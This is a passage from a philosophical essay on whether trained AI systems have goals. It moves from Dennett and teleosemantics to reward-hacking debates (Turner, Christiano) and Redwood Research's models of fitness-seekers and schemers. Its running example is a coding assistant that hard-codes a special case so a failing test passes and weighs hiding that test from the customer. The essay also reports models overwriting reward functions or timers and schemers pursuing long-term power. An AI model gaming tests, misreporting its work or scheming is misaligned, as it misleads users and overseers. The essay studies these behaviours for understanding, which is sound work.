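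Someone who takes this stance towards the coding assistant looks for the description that best predicts what it does now. Suppose a proper repair makes an old test fail in ten projects, and the assistant forces the test to pass in nine of them. "It wants test runs without failures" predicts nine of the ten results, while "It wants to help the customer" predicts one, unless we add that the assistant usually believes the old tests are right. A helpful assistant that thought the March total was 412 would also add the special case. An interpreter therefore has to check the assistant's beliefs separately, for example by asking it to calculate the March total from the orders. Researchers have since developed formal measures of goal-directedness based on the intentional stance.

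These predictions don't depend on the deleted grader. Dennett even thinks that an object's present abilities can be a better guide to its function than its maker's intentions. Someone may try hard to make a pocket watch and produce something that is useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Similarly, we can't learn how best to predict the assistant from a developer's sincere statement that it trained the assistant to be helpful. Dennett still uses history, as in his answer about the first quarter-balboa, but he treats the franchise owner's choice as one more event that needs interpreting, because the owner might be a fool.

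*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* remarks that critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that we are free to adopt this stance or not. If having a goal depends on somebody's choice of stance, goals seem too insubstantial to explain anything. Whether the assistant will force the March test to pass doesn't depend on how we describe the assistant. Dennett can answer that we choose only whether to use the pattern in its behaviour, and that the pattern is there either way. This answer works well where one description clearly predicts best. Where two descriptions predict equally well in every case, he has to say that the assistant's goal is indeterminate between them.

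### Functions and the frog

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, which usually depends on what it was selected for in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the heart as an example of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the function and thumping is a side effect. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say it malfunctions.

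Teleosemantic theories can use functions to explain error. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a mental state represented whatever causes it, your state would represent cats or crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake. A teleosemantic theory can exclude the paper because responding to paper isn't part of the state's function.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, gives a basic version. A state represents that *p* if two conditions hold:

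- The state's history sets a norm on which it should occur only if *p*. Such a norm exists if the presence of *p* on past occasions helps to explain why states of this kind persisted.
- The same norm assigns a different condition to each other state in the system. This excludes background conditions such as oxygen in the air, which all the states need alike.

The standard test case is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things. An internal state, R, links what the frog sees to the movement of its tongue. R might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. All three satisfy the basic version, because past frogs got food by catching flies, and caught flies by catching small dark moving things. An airgun pellet may also trigger R, but swallowing pellets never helped a frog, so R doesn't represent pellets. The choice among the three candidates determines when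 the frog is wrong. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if R represents food, but not if R represents a small dark moving thing.

Ruth Millikan holds that R represents food. She looks at the "consumer" of R, the system that uses it, which here is the frog's prey-catching system. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so that is the condition R is supposed to match. But past success also depended on many other conditions, such as the fly being free of infection and no crow standing nearby. If R represents everything that had to be true for past success, it seems to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow near it", which is far too specific.

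Paul Pietroski raises another objection with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes the property a state represents from the property that causes it.

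Karen Neander says that R represents the small dark moving thing. She argues that selection can favour a visual system only for responses it has. Nothing in the frog's eye or brain responds to whether an object is nutritious, so R can't have the function of responding to nutrition. On her theory the kimu represent red. A healthy frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has. But R also responds to the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which we don't want to say it represents. Neander replies that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. According to Bergman, many think this reply fails.

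Fred Dretske holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, where a state indicates a condition if, in normal surroundings, it occurs only when the condition holds. He was troubled by the case of certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths, the magnets have either misrepresented where the mud is or correctly represented the local magnetic field, and Dretske saw no way to decide which. In 1986 he proposed that a state has a determinate content only if the creature can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what the state represents. A frog hardly learns new ways to recognise prey, so by this standard the frog's state R has no single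 content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, after which the list of cues is complete.

Dretske's emphasis on learning makes his view relevant to trained systems. He told Dennett that an artifact could not have original meaning from the moment of its creation but might acquire it through learning. Jerry Fodor criticised an earlier version of the theory, which allowed error only after a learning period had ended, by asking whether anything marks that end. Any such line looks arbitrary for an animal, but our assistant's learning period ends when the developer stops updating the weights. It would resume if the developer trained the assistant on customers' work.

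### Does it matter if content is indeterminate?

Fodor also objected that selection can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's pond is a fly, then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection can distinguish between them because it is a causal process. A heart's pumping and thumping also always occur together, but only the pumping contributed to survival.

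This reply rules out side effects, but it doesn't show which link in a single causal chain is the function. Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Every link helped the gene spread, so every link seems to belong to its function. Similarly, the frog's detecting dark moving things and its getting fed are links in one chain.

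Bergman suggests that we accept this indeterminacy. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair, and we communicate well with it. R is similar because its possible contents form a short, orderly range, from small dark moving things up to food. Saul Kripke described a much worse kind of indeterminacy, in which a word's past uses would be compatible with any future use, so the word would mean nothing. But the frog's history excludes pellets and passing helicopters.

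He also argues that the indeterminacy is real. Millikan and Neander disagree even about what a successful theory should say about the frog. Philosophers who want content to make sense of behaviour say that R represents food, while those who want it to match what the animal can tell apart say that R represents small dark moving things. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that R has several contents, each useful for different explanations. Inferring this from disagreement among philosophers is risky, because they also disagree about many questions that have answers. But we lose little by accepting his proposal, because we can still predict the frog's behaviour from all the facts about what triggers R and what made R useful.

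Human beliefs seem to have much more definite contents, and Bergman explains this by their role in inference. Imagine a frog that learns not to snap when it hears the pop of an airgun just before a small dark thing flies past. It is more natural to say that R was about food all along and the frog has become better at recognising it than to say that R was about small dark things and the frog has learned to miss some of them. In general, a state that many kinds of evidence can produce isn't tied to one cue, and a state that contributes to many kinds of action isn't tied to the success of one action. Bergman leaves desires aside, so applying this to goals is a further step. But if T became weak whenever the assistant learned that a passing test was faulty, and also guided what the assistant asked and explained to the customer, that would favour the view that T is about working software.

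### What training selected T for

Goals, unlike perceptions, are supposed to bring something about. On David Papineau's teleosemantic theory, a desire is for the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. A desire that selection favoured because it led our ancestors to get food is a desire for food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several problems for this view. People want sex without wanting babies, though the babies may be what mattered for selection. They also want to smoke, which selection never favoured. And someone could be the first person to want to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, and that desire would have no history of selection. Papineau can answer that new desires combine concepts whose contents come from older ones, but he then has to explain why only some desires get their content this way.

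Training resembles selection in that it preserves some features of a network because of their effects. When T led the assistant to a proper repair in training, the repair made the tests pass, the passing tests produced a high score, and the score caused the algorithm to strengthen T. Neat indentation may have accompanied good repairs, but if it affected neither the test results nor the reward model's score, it was a side effect, like the heart's thumping. The repair, the passing tests and the score all helped cause T to be strengthened, so the basic version of teleosemantics allows T to be about any of them.

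Neander's reasoning suggests that T is about test runs. The assistant could see test output during training, but its reward was not among its inputs, so T could not respond to reward itself. Millikan's reasoning need not lead to reward either, even though a high score was needed every time T was strengthened. Reward is the quantity that the selection process counts, so in this history it corresponds more closely to the frog's offspring than to its food, and hardly anyone thinks that R represents offspring. A theorist who stops at food in the frog's case therefore has a reason to stop at what earned reward in the assistant's case. Millikan's critics dispute whether her theory provides a principled place to stop.

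Reward could then explain why the assistant has T even if the assistant does not pursue reward. Dennett describes a similar case. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. This reason explains why cuckoos behave as they do, but the chick surely has no inkling of it. Dennett thinks such a reason can belong to the animal itself to a greater or lesser degree. Similarly, reward would be much more the assistant's own reason if the assistant had read about its training and planned around its score than if it merely had T.

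In the customer's project, T is strong for the special case for March, and these theories have different implications for what T is about. If T's function is to produce working repairs, then T misrepresents the special case, much as the frog's R misrepresents a pellet if R is about food. If T's function is to produce test runs without failures, the special case is what T is for. If T's function is to get a high score, T is about something that can't happen, because nothing will score the output. This last reading is possible even though the grader no longer exists, because T got its content while the grader was running. Teleosemantics has more trouble with objects that never existed, such as unicorns or a flawless grader, and has to explain representations of them as built from simpler ones.

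After training, the developer may also have compared several versions of the assistant and released this one because it did best on real customers' bugs, much as the franchise owner chose a two-bitser for Panama. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a trait's function, which is why a penguin's flippers are not for flying. By that standard, the assistant as a whole is for repairing customers' software, and the special case is a failure. It doesn't follow that T has the same function, because releasing a version keeps all its parts, including any that didn't help it do best.

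Someone using the intentional stance does not need to find an error. If "it wants test runs without failures" is the best predictor, then the special case is a success by the assistant's own standard, even if it serves the customer badly. This verdict is more useful for predicting the next edit. The historical theories can explain why the assistant has T, and they suggest cases in which T might mislead it.

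### Which trained systems have goals

So far we have assumed that the assistant can have goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this depends on how it learned. He claims that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, with goals of their own, while those trained by supervised learning are not.

In supervised learning, the system gets an input, produces an output, and then receives the correct output for that input. One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It meets Dretske's conditions for agency. It learns to produce certain outputs in response to internal states, partly because those states correspond to features of the images. Butlin thinks this shows the conditions are too weak. AlexNet's answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for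 the sake of what follows.

His contrasting example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A move may earn nothing and still be needed to reach a place where points are available. DQN deals with this by estimating the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s*, meaning the total reward to expect afterwards. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

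R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward that the move has just earned, s′ is the state it led to, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount on later reward. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a coin worth 10 points, that γ is 0.9, and that all the estimates start at 0. Picking up the coin gives an error of 10, so its estimated value rises, eventually to about 10. The next time DQN opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimated value of opening the door therefore rises too, and DQN comes to open doors because of what lies behind them.

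On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of learning that uses information about how outputs change later inputs to increase a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. A heart has a function but no goal, because it wasn't shaped by this kind of learning. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The same goes for a language model trained only to predict the next word, because its predictions don't affect the text it sees in training.

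Butlin's account is well suited to deployment because an agent remains an agent when learning stops, as its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Our coding assistant would not have been an agent after its first stage of training, on next-word prediction. In the later stage it ran commands, saw the results and acted on them, and a reward at the end strengthened the steps of the better attempts. Butlin doesn't discuss this method, but he does count a simple one that averages the total reward following each action, without representing where the action leads. The assistant therefore seems to qualify as an agent, and to have become one gradually as reinforcement learning came to explain more of what it did.

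This doesn't mean that the assistant is thinking about reward. Butlin explains an agent's actions by how such actions contributed to reward, which gives a standard for whether they succeed or fail. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In the terms of the previous section, his account might support a report that relates the assistant to reward, but not the *de dicto* report that the assistant represents its goal as reward.

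Butlin's account conflicts most clearly with the intentional stance over imitation. Suppose a developer records everything our assistant does and trains a second network to imitate it by supervised learning. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the consequences of its actions. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. An interpreter would ascribe the same goals to the original and the copy, since the same description predicts both. The customer has little reason to care about the difference if both add the special case for March. It could still matter in unfamiliar projects, where the copy may behave differently because it only approximates the original.

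### The reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed another account, the reward theory of desire. It holds that to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, where a reward is whatever drives a certain kind of learning. If you want your team to win, learning that it has won sends a signal through your brain that strengthens the dispositions that led up to it. Desires usually also move us to act and give us pleasure when we satisfy them, but on this theory those are typical effects of desire, not what desire is.

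On this theory, you want the win rather than the reward signal, because your representation of the win sets off the signal. In the coding assistant's training, the learning signal came from tests and a reward model outside the network, not from the assistant's own representations, so the assistant on its own doesn't seem to meet the definition. If we count the assistant and its grader as one system, that system wants whatever the grader responds to, such as passing tests. But the developer separates the two at deployment, and then there is no learning for representations to drive.

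A common objection to the theory is that wanting and learning seem separable. A person who lost the ability to learn from reward after a brain injury could apparently still want a glass of water and get up to fetch one. Such learning may explain how we acquire many of our desires without being what a desire is. If wanting something is mainly being disposed to bring it about, as many philosophers think, an assistant with fixed weights can want things as easily as one that is still learning. The dispute matters more for AI than for people, because people rarely stop learning, while deployed systems often do.

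### Reading values off a network

Examining the network more closely may not settle what T is about. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks that a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the content of its values, and that we don't know how to match the states of neural networks to steps of reasoning. Teleosemantics gives one reason why the state may not be enough, since it allows two physically identical systems with different histories to represent different things. Petersen is content to define values by a system's inputs, internal processing and outputs. A powerful system that acts just as though it valued paperclips above everything else is equally dangerous whether or not philosophers grant that it has real values.

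Someone who knew that T concerned test runs would still need to know whether the assistant wants them for their own sake. Petersen gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights, but it will give up the queen to win the game. The queen has instrumental value for it, and winning has final value. A researcher who found a state in AlphaZero that tracked the safety of its queen might wrongly conclude that its goal was to protect the queen.

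A single state can also work as both an instruction and a belief. A state that directs an animal to gather purple berries is an instruction to its limbs, but relative to the animal's need for food, it is a hypothesis about how to get nutrition. Likewise, T might direct the assistant to make the tests pass and also be a hypothesis that passing tests is how to get a high score, or how to help.

Petersen also discusses an argument that no system can learn its final values. Learning requires a standard for measuring error. If a system adjusts a goal to meet some standard, that standard was its final goal all along, and the adjusted goal is only a means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this to reinforcement learning. He thinks the system learns better estimates of what leads to reward, while reward remains its final value. If he is right, our assistant's final goal is reward, whatever T is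 about.

The argument depends on what we count as the system. It works best for an agent that contains its own reward function and uses it. The developer's training software calculated our assistant's reward, and the customer receives only the network. That network may contain a representation of reward that T serves, or it may contain T without any such representation. In the second case, making tests pass was a means to reward for the network and training software together, but it is a final goal for the network alone.

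## What the training process implies about a system's goals

In training, T grew stronger because it led to high scores. Whether this means the assistant wants high scores depends on what a reward does to a network.

### One update, with numbers

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Group Relative Policy Optimization and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is the simplest, and a common version of it changes the weights by this rule:

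θ ← θ + η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, and π(a | s) for the policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more probable. The advantage, A, is the reward for the attempt minus the average reward for attempts at the same task.

A toy policy has a single weight, θ, and two possible actions, correcting a faulty date comparison and hard-coding an answer. Its probability of correcting the comparison is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. It tries each action once. The correction passes the tests and gets a reward of 1.8, while the hard-coded answer fails and gets 0.8. The average reward is 1.3, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the correction and −0.5 for the hard-coded answer. With a learning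 rate of η = 1, each attempt adds 0.25 to θ. The new θ is 0.5, and the probability of correcting the comparison rises to about 0.62.

With rewards of 3.6 and 1.6, θ would have risen to 1 and the probability to about 0.73. Adding 10 to both rewards would have changed nothing, because the average would have risen by 10 too. Reward determines how far and in which direction the weight moves, but the trained policy is just the number 0.5. Nobody could tell from that number whether the rewards were 1.8 and 0.8 with a step size of 1, or 3.6 and 1.6 with a step size of one half. Training made the toy policy earn more reward even though the policy has nowhere to represent reward.

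A large language model can represent reward. The gradient covers all the weights that affected the action, so if thoughts about reward helped to produce a successful repair, the update will tend to strengthen them along with everything else that helped. Training can therefore produce a policy that pursues reward, but it doesn't have to.

### Turner's argument and its critics

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward reinforces whatever thinking led to it, and that this thinking is usually about something other than reward. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens rules like "if there is trash in view, grab it". If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, Turner sees no reason why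 it would press the button itself. Training has never reinforced thoughts about the button, and a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to care about buttons.

In reply to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that maximizes reward, but they assume conditions that no real system meets, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a real agent.

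Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought may be reinforced. He expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary desires about reward, as many people do.

In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the outcomes of its attempts, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. PPO and REINFORCE are both such methods, so the restricted argument still covers our coding assistant. But the restriction applies to the training algorithm, and the policy it produces may work quite differently. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and which lever that is might change from time to time. If the network receives its past rewards as input, a model-free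 algorithm can teach it to switch levers after a run of zeros. It will keep doing so after training ends, with its weights fixed, as long as somebody supplies the rewards. Reward then guides its choices as well as its training. A network without that input will keep pulling the lever that used to give a reward. Our assistant doesn't see its reward either, but it does see test results, which are a close substitute.

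Christiano, whose definition of alignment came up earlier, objected in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a system understands the world well, he argued, choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so training will favour it over time. A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant approaches a task by working out what the grader rewards. Let *r₁* be its average reward when it does this, and *r₀* its average reward when it just thinks about the task. Its overall average is

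*q* × *r₁* + (1 − *q*) × *r₀*

and the policy gradient pushes the log-odds of *q* upwards in proportion to

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*r₁* − *r₀*).

With *r₁* = 0.8 and *r₀* = 0.6, the push is about 0.002 when *q* is 0.01 and 0.05 when *q* is 0.5. The factor *q* reflects Turner's point that training can hardly strengthen a way of thinking that almost never occurs. The gap between *r₁* and *r₀* reflects Christiano's point that a way of thinking that gets more reward will grow, and will grow faster as it becomes common.

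The size of the gap depends on the grader. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks an agent could plausibly learn to want task completion if completing the task matches reward everywhere except where the agent can seize control of the reward itself. He finds this less plausible when there are small deviations everywhere, as when a system learning from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, stresses the order of events. Finishing the task and getting reward may coincide in the first few examples, which could leave the agent liking the idea of either or both. He thinks it is hard to predict which.

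### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

Reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its developers did not intend, looks like direct evidence against Turner. The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems mostly found such tricks by accident, while recent language models often reason about their evaluation and then deliberately take a misaligned action to get a high reward. Researchers have also begun to measure reward-seeking, which OpenAI define as when a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

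Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* answers that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests. The other is optimizing the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the stored reward with the largest possible number or by searching for the output that a particular reward model scores highest. His earlier essay was about optimizing the reward signal, and he thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an experiment that gradually led it towards doing so. He also doubts that a model's written reasoning can settle the matter, because different motives could produce a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X".

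Turner is right that hard-coded answers don't show a desire for the number, but they don't rule one out, since an assistant that wanted a high reward and couldn't reach the number would also game the tests. He also concedes that his original argument missed something about language models. He had assumed that an agent learns the concept of reward long after it has acquired other values, as people do. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward, and *q* in the calculation above may not start out tiny. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

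The two kinds of hacking can also be hard to tell apart. One commenter mentions a model that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. It is unclear whether the timer was part of the reward or one of the things the reward measured. Someone else suggests drawing the causal chain from action to reward and asking where the model intervened. By that method, the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be. Another commenter thinks that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with test code. That goal is closer to reward than to what people intend, but the commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit the reward itself if it could.

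### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Buck Shlegeris and Alex Mallen, both of Redwood Research, published a model that extends such a chain past reward and into deployment. They call it the behavioral selection model. It starts from *cognitive patterns*, computations inside a network that influence what it does, and asks which of them act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. For a coding agent, the main line of the causal graph runs roughly like this:

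an edit → a test run without failures → a high score from the grader → high reward → strengthening of the pattern behind the edit → influence on behaviour in deployment → long-run effects of that influence

A pattern is an X-seeker if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X, where X can be any point on the graph. For instance, T might seek failure-free test runs, or it might seek reward. The definition resembles a *de dicto* ascription because it depends on what the pattern believes. A reward-seeker that is mistaken about the grader will therefore do things that earn no reward.

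Redwood Research describe three families of motivation that could each lead to nearly the best possible behaviour in training:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to influence behaviour in deployment, or want something shortly before it on the graph, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something further along, such as long-term power. They seek influence in deployment as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives from earlier on the graph, such as hard-coding test answers and flattering the user, which together happen to earn as much as possible.

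Fit with training alone doesn't show whether a model is a reward-seeker, a schemer or a kludge. If all three would produce the same edits on every training task, they earn the same reward, the gap *r₁* − *r₀* is zero, and the update doesn't favour any of them. Yet they may behave very differently when new options appear in deployment. These three are also not the only possibilities. The intended motivations may fit nearly as well if the model is told during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable, because following instructions and earning reward then no longer conflict.

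When several goals fit the training equally well, something else must determine which one the system learns. Redwood Research calls these other influences "implicit priors". The main candidate is simplicity. A fitness-seeker has one goal that applies in every context, so tasks of every kind can strengthen it, whereas only tasks involving dates can strengthen a habit of checking date comparisons. Turner observed the same thing in 2022 about agents with broad training, though he added that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. However, a narrow habit may need much less computation than reasoning about graders.

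Schemers also have the simplicity of a single goal, but they need an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't". Training never uses the second half of this rule, so it might fade from disuse and leave a fitness-seeker. The same argument counts against some fitness-seekers, because one that wants influence may rarely need to pursue it in training by any means other than reward. These arguments are plausible but not quantitative. They make some goals more credible than others, but they don't show which goal a particular assistant has.

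Even among fitness-seekers, "it wants reward" can refer to several things that coincide in ordinary training. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not be a whole conversation. If the assistant repairs a bug and then gets a separate reward for reviewing its own work, the repair and the review are different episodes. "Reward" can also mean either the value used to update the assistant's weights or the value recorded in the logs. If a bug allowed the assistant to change the first value without changing the second, an assistant that wanted the first to be high would exploit the bug, even when the tests failed and the logged reward was low.

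A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares about the quantity that reinforces each single action. In basic policy-gradient training this is the return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the rewards at three successive steps are 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The returns are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Language models commonly get one reward at the end without discounting, so every step has the same return as every other, and a seeker of return acts just like a seeker of reward on the episode. Finally, a *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the pattern that does the work in deployment, and would give up reward to get there.

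Redwood Research also mentions an assistant that sincerely thinks of itself as helpful but has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward. It behaves mostly like a reward-seeker. But it is trying to do what the user wants, whatever that turns out to be, so evidence that the user wants something else might improve its behaviour. Its training scores would not distinguish it from an assistant that wants reward.

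The behavioral selection model omits several influences that could matter more than the factors it includes. It treats motivations as products of selection on behaviour and largely leaves out the order in which a network discovers them. It also does not cover how a system's reflection on its motivations might change them, which Mallen allows may turn out to be the dominant influence. He compares AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as on what selection favoured in their ancestors. Systems that share notes and memories could likewise acquire goals from one another in deployment, long after the last reward was computed.

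### A reward-seeker with no reward in view

Under the model, reward-seeking is a plausible result of training. Redwood Research asks what an assistant that cares only about reward would do in deployment if its understanding of the situation included no reward.

A system that seeks reward may never be deployed without it. Developers want useful work from the system and will probably do what is needed to get it, which might include continuing to train it on customers' tasks. The system could then seek reward in deployment. If deployment offers no reward, the system might act as though it were still in training, or fall back on whatever other drives it has.

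Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a less reassuring possibility, in which an assistant that has always thought of itself as wanting a high reward gets striking evidence that there is none. For instance, it can see that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and it knows that the developer doesn't train systems in deployment. What it does next is "quite underdetermined", perhaps even from its own point of view. It might then reflect on what to pursue, and could settle on almost any goal.

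Two kinds of fitness-seeker act differently when they have evidence that they are deployed. A *conditioning* fitness-seeker always acts as if it were in training. However strong the evidence of deployment, it imagines the most likely way its situation could still be a training task and does what would earn reward there. A *non-conditioning* fitness-seeker gives its desire for reward more weight the more likely it thinks it is to be in training. When it becomes confident that nobody will modify it, its other motivations count for more.

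For an assistant that wants only reward, both rules lead to the same choices whenever *p* is above zero. The difference appears once the assistant also cares about something else. Suppose it has repaired the monthly report and must decide whether to tell the customer about the failing March test. It expects that in training, staying silent would earn 1.8 and telling the customer would earn 1.4, because the reward model might treat the remark as a sign that the issue remains. It also cares a little about the customer, which adds 0.1 to the value of telling them.

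A conditioning assistant says nothing, whatever *p* is, because 1.8 is greater than 1.4 + 0.1. A non-conditioning assistant compares 1.8 × *p* with 1.4 × *p* + 0.1, so it stays silent only if *p* is above 0.25. At *p* = 0.1 the values are 0.18 and 0.24, so it tells the customer. A weak desire can determine what the assistant does once the desire for reward has shrunk. This is good if the weak desire is to help, but Redwood Research points out that a weak desire for long-term power could gain influence in the same way.

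Training arguably favours conditioning, because a non-conditioning assistant will sometimes think it is deployed when it is in training, follow its other motivations, and lose reward. In the example, this happens on any training task where *p* falls below 0.25. But if *p* never falls below 0.3 in training, the two assistants always make the same choice there, and reward cannot favour either one. They may still choose differently in deployment if the evidence lowers *p* to 0.1. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether training includes tasks that look as much like deployment as deployment does. By this reasoning, a developer who makes training tasks more realistic would also increase the pressure towards conditioning.

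The main argument for non-conditioning is that nothing rules it out. It requires no special rule about imagining oneself in training, only a desire for reward that matters less when reward seems unlikely, which is how people usually treat chances of getting what they want. Conditioning is stranger than non-conditioning if the assistant wants to receive reward, but it is natural if the assistant wants to produce output that would score well if graded, a goal it can meet even when no grader exists.

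*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* raises a related problem for safety training. An assistant might learn to behave well only because it believes that good behaviour pleases its grader, and it could then stop behaving well where it sees no clear grader to please. The assistant might also sort situations by what their graders check, in which case training it to be honest in one kind of situation would teach it little about the others.

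Redwood Research doubts that such goals will remain central as systems become more powerful. The concepts of reward, return and influence apply poorly in many situations. An agent that could take full control of the reward process would have to decide whether a reward it gives itself counts. It is also unclear what a desire for reward on the current episode implies about what should happen to the stars. In training, the assistant never has to answer such questions, because somebody else has fixed the grader and the length of the episode. A system that considers a much wider range of actions will meet them often, and may come to rely on goals that give it clearer guidance. The difficulty seems worst for goals about an actual reward. A goal about how the training grader would have scored an output still makes sense in many situations where no grader exists, although it too becomes vague when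 the situation is nothing like a training task.

### A score that exists because the developer says so

A developer could instead try to choose in advance what "score" means to a system. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes teaching models a desire to score well on the current task, with the score defined as a function of the output that the developer sets. During reinforcement learning, this function computes the reward. In deployment, the developer announces that every output gets the maximum score. According to the paper, the score isn't a number stored anywhere, so the developer's statement determines whether the model got what it wanted, and the model doesn't need to check a database.

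They compare this with school grades. If a teacher mistakenly records too low a grade, some good students will still be proud that their work has everything the teacher was looking for, because the recorded grade wasn't what they wanted. On this view, a missing reward signal doesn't frustrate the assistant's desire, because the assistant never desired the signal itself.

In the March test example, silence and candour would now both earn the maximum, so the assistant tells the customer because candour earns an extra 0.1. A pure reward-seeker at *p* = 0 is also indifferent between its options, but that is because every action is worth nothing to it, whereas this assistant gets the maximum score either way. Both kinds of indifference depend on what the system believes. An assistant that suspects it is really in training, under a scoring function the developer hasn't mentioned, still has a reason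 to stay silent. An assistant that wants the value used to update its weights has a different goal, which no announcement can satisfy. Teaching a model this definition of "score" doesn't guarantee that the model learns it.

### Does a predictor aim at a text that does not exist?

Next-word prediction raises the same puzzle. Suppose the customer asks for a letter apologising for the faulty reports, and a network trained only on prediction writes one. We could say that the network is trying to predict a letter that doesn't exist, or that training selected it for accuracy without making accuracy its goal.

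The update rule gives no help to the first description. When a network learns to predict, each step moves its weights by

θ ← θ + η × ∇ log π(w | text)

where *w* is the word that actually came next. This is the policy-gradient rule with an advantage of 1, except that the word comes from the text and not from the network's own choice. Take a toy network that gives two words equal probability, and use a step size of 1. When the text contains the first word, θ goes from 0 to 0.5 and the word's probability rises to about 0.62. That is exactly the policy that came out of the repair example. The weight retains no sign of whether a loss or a reward put it there.

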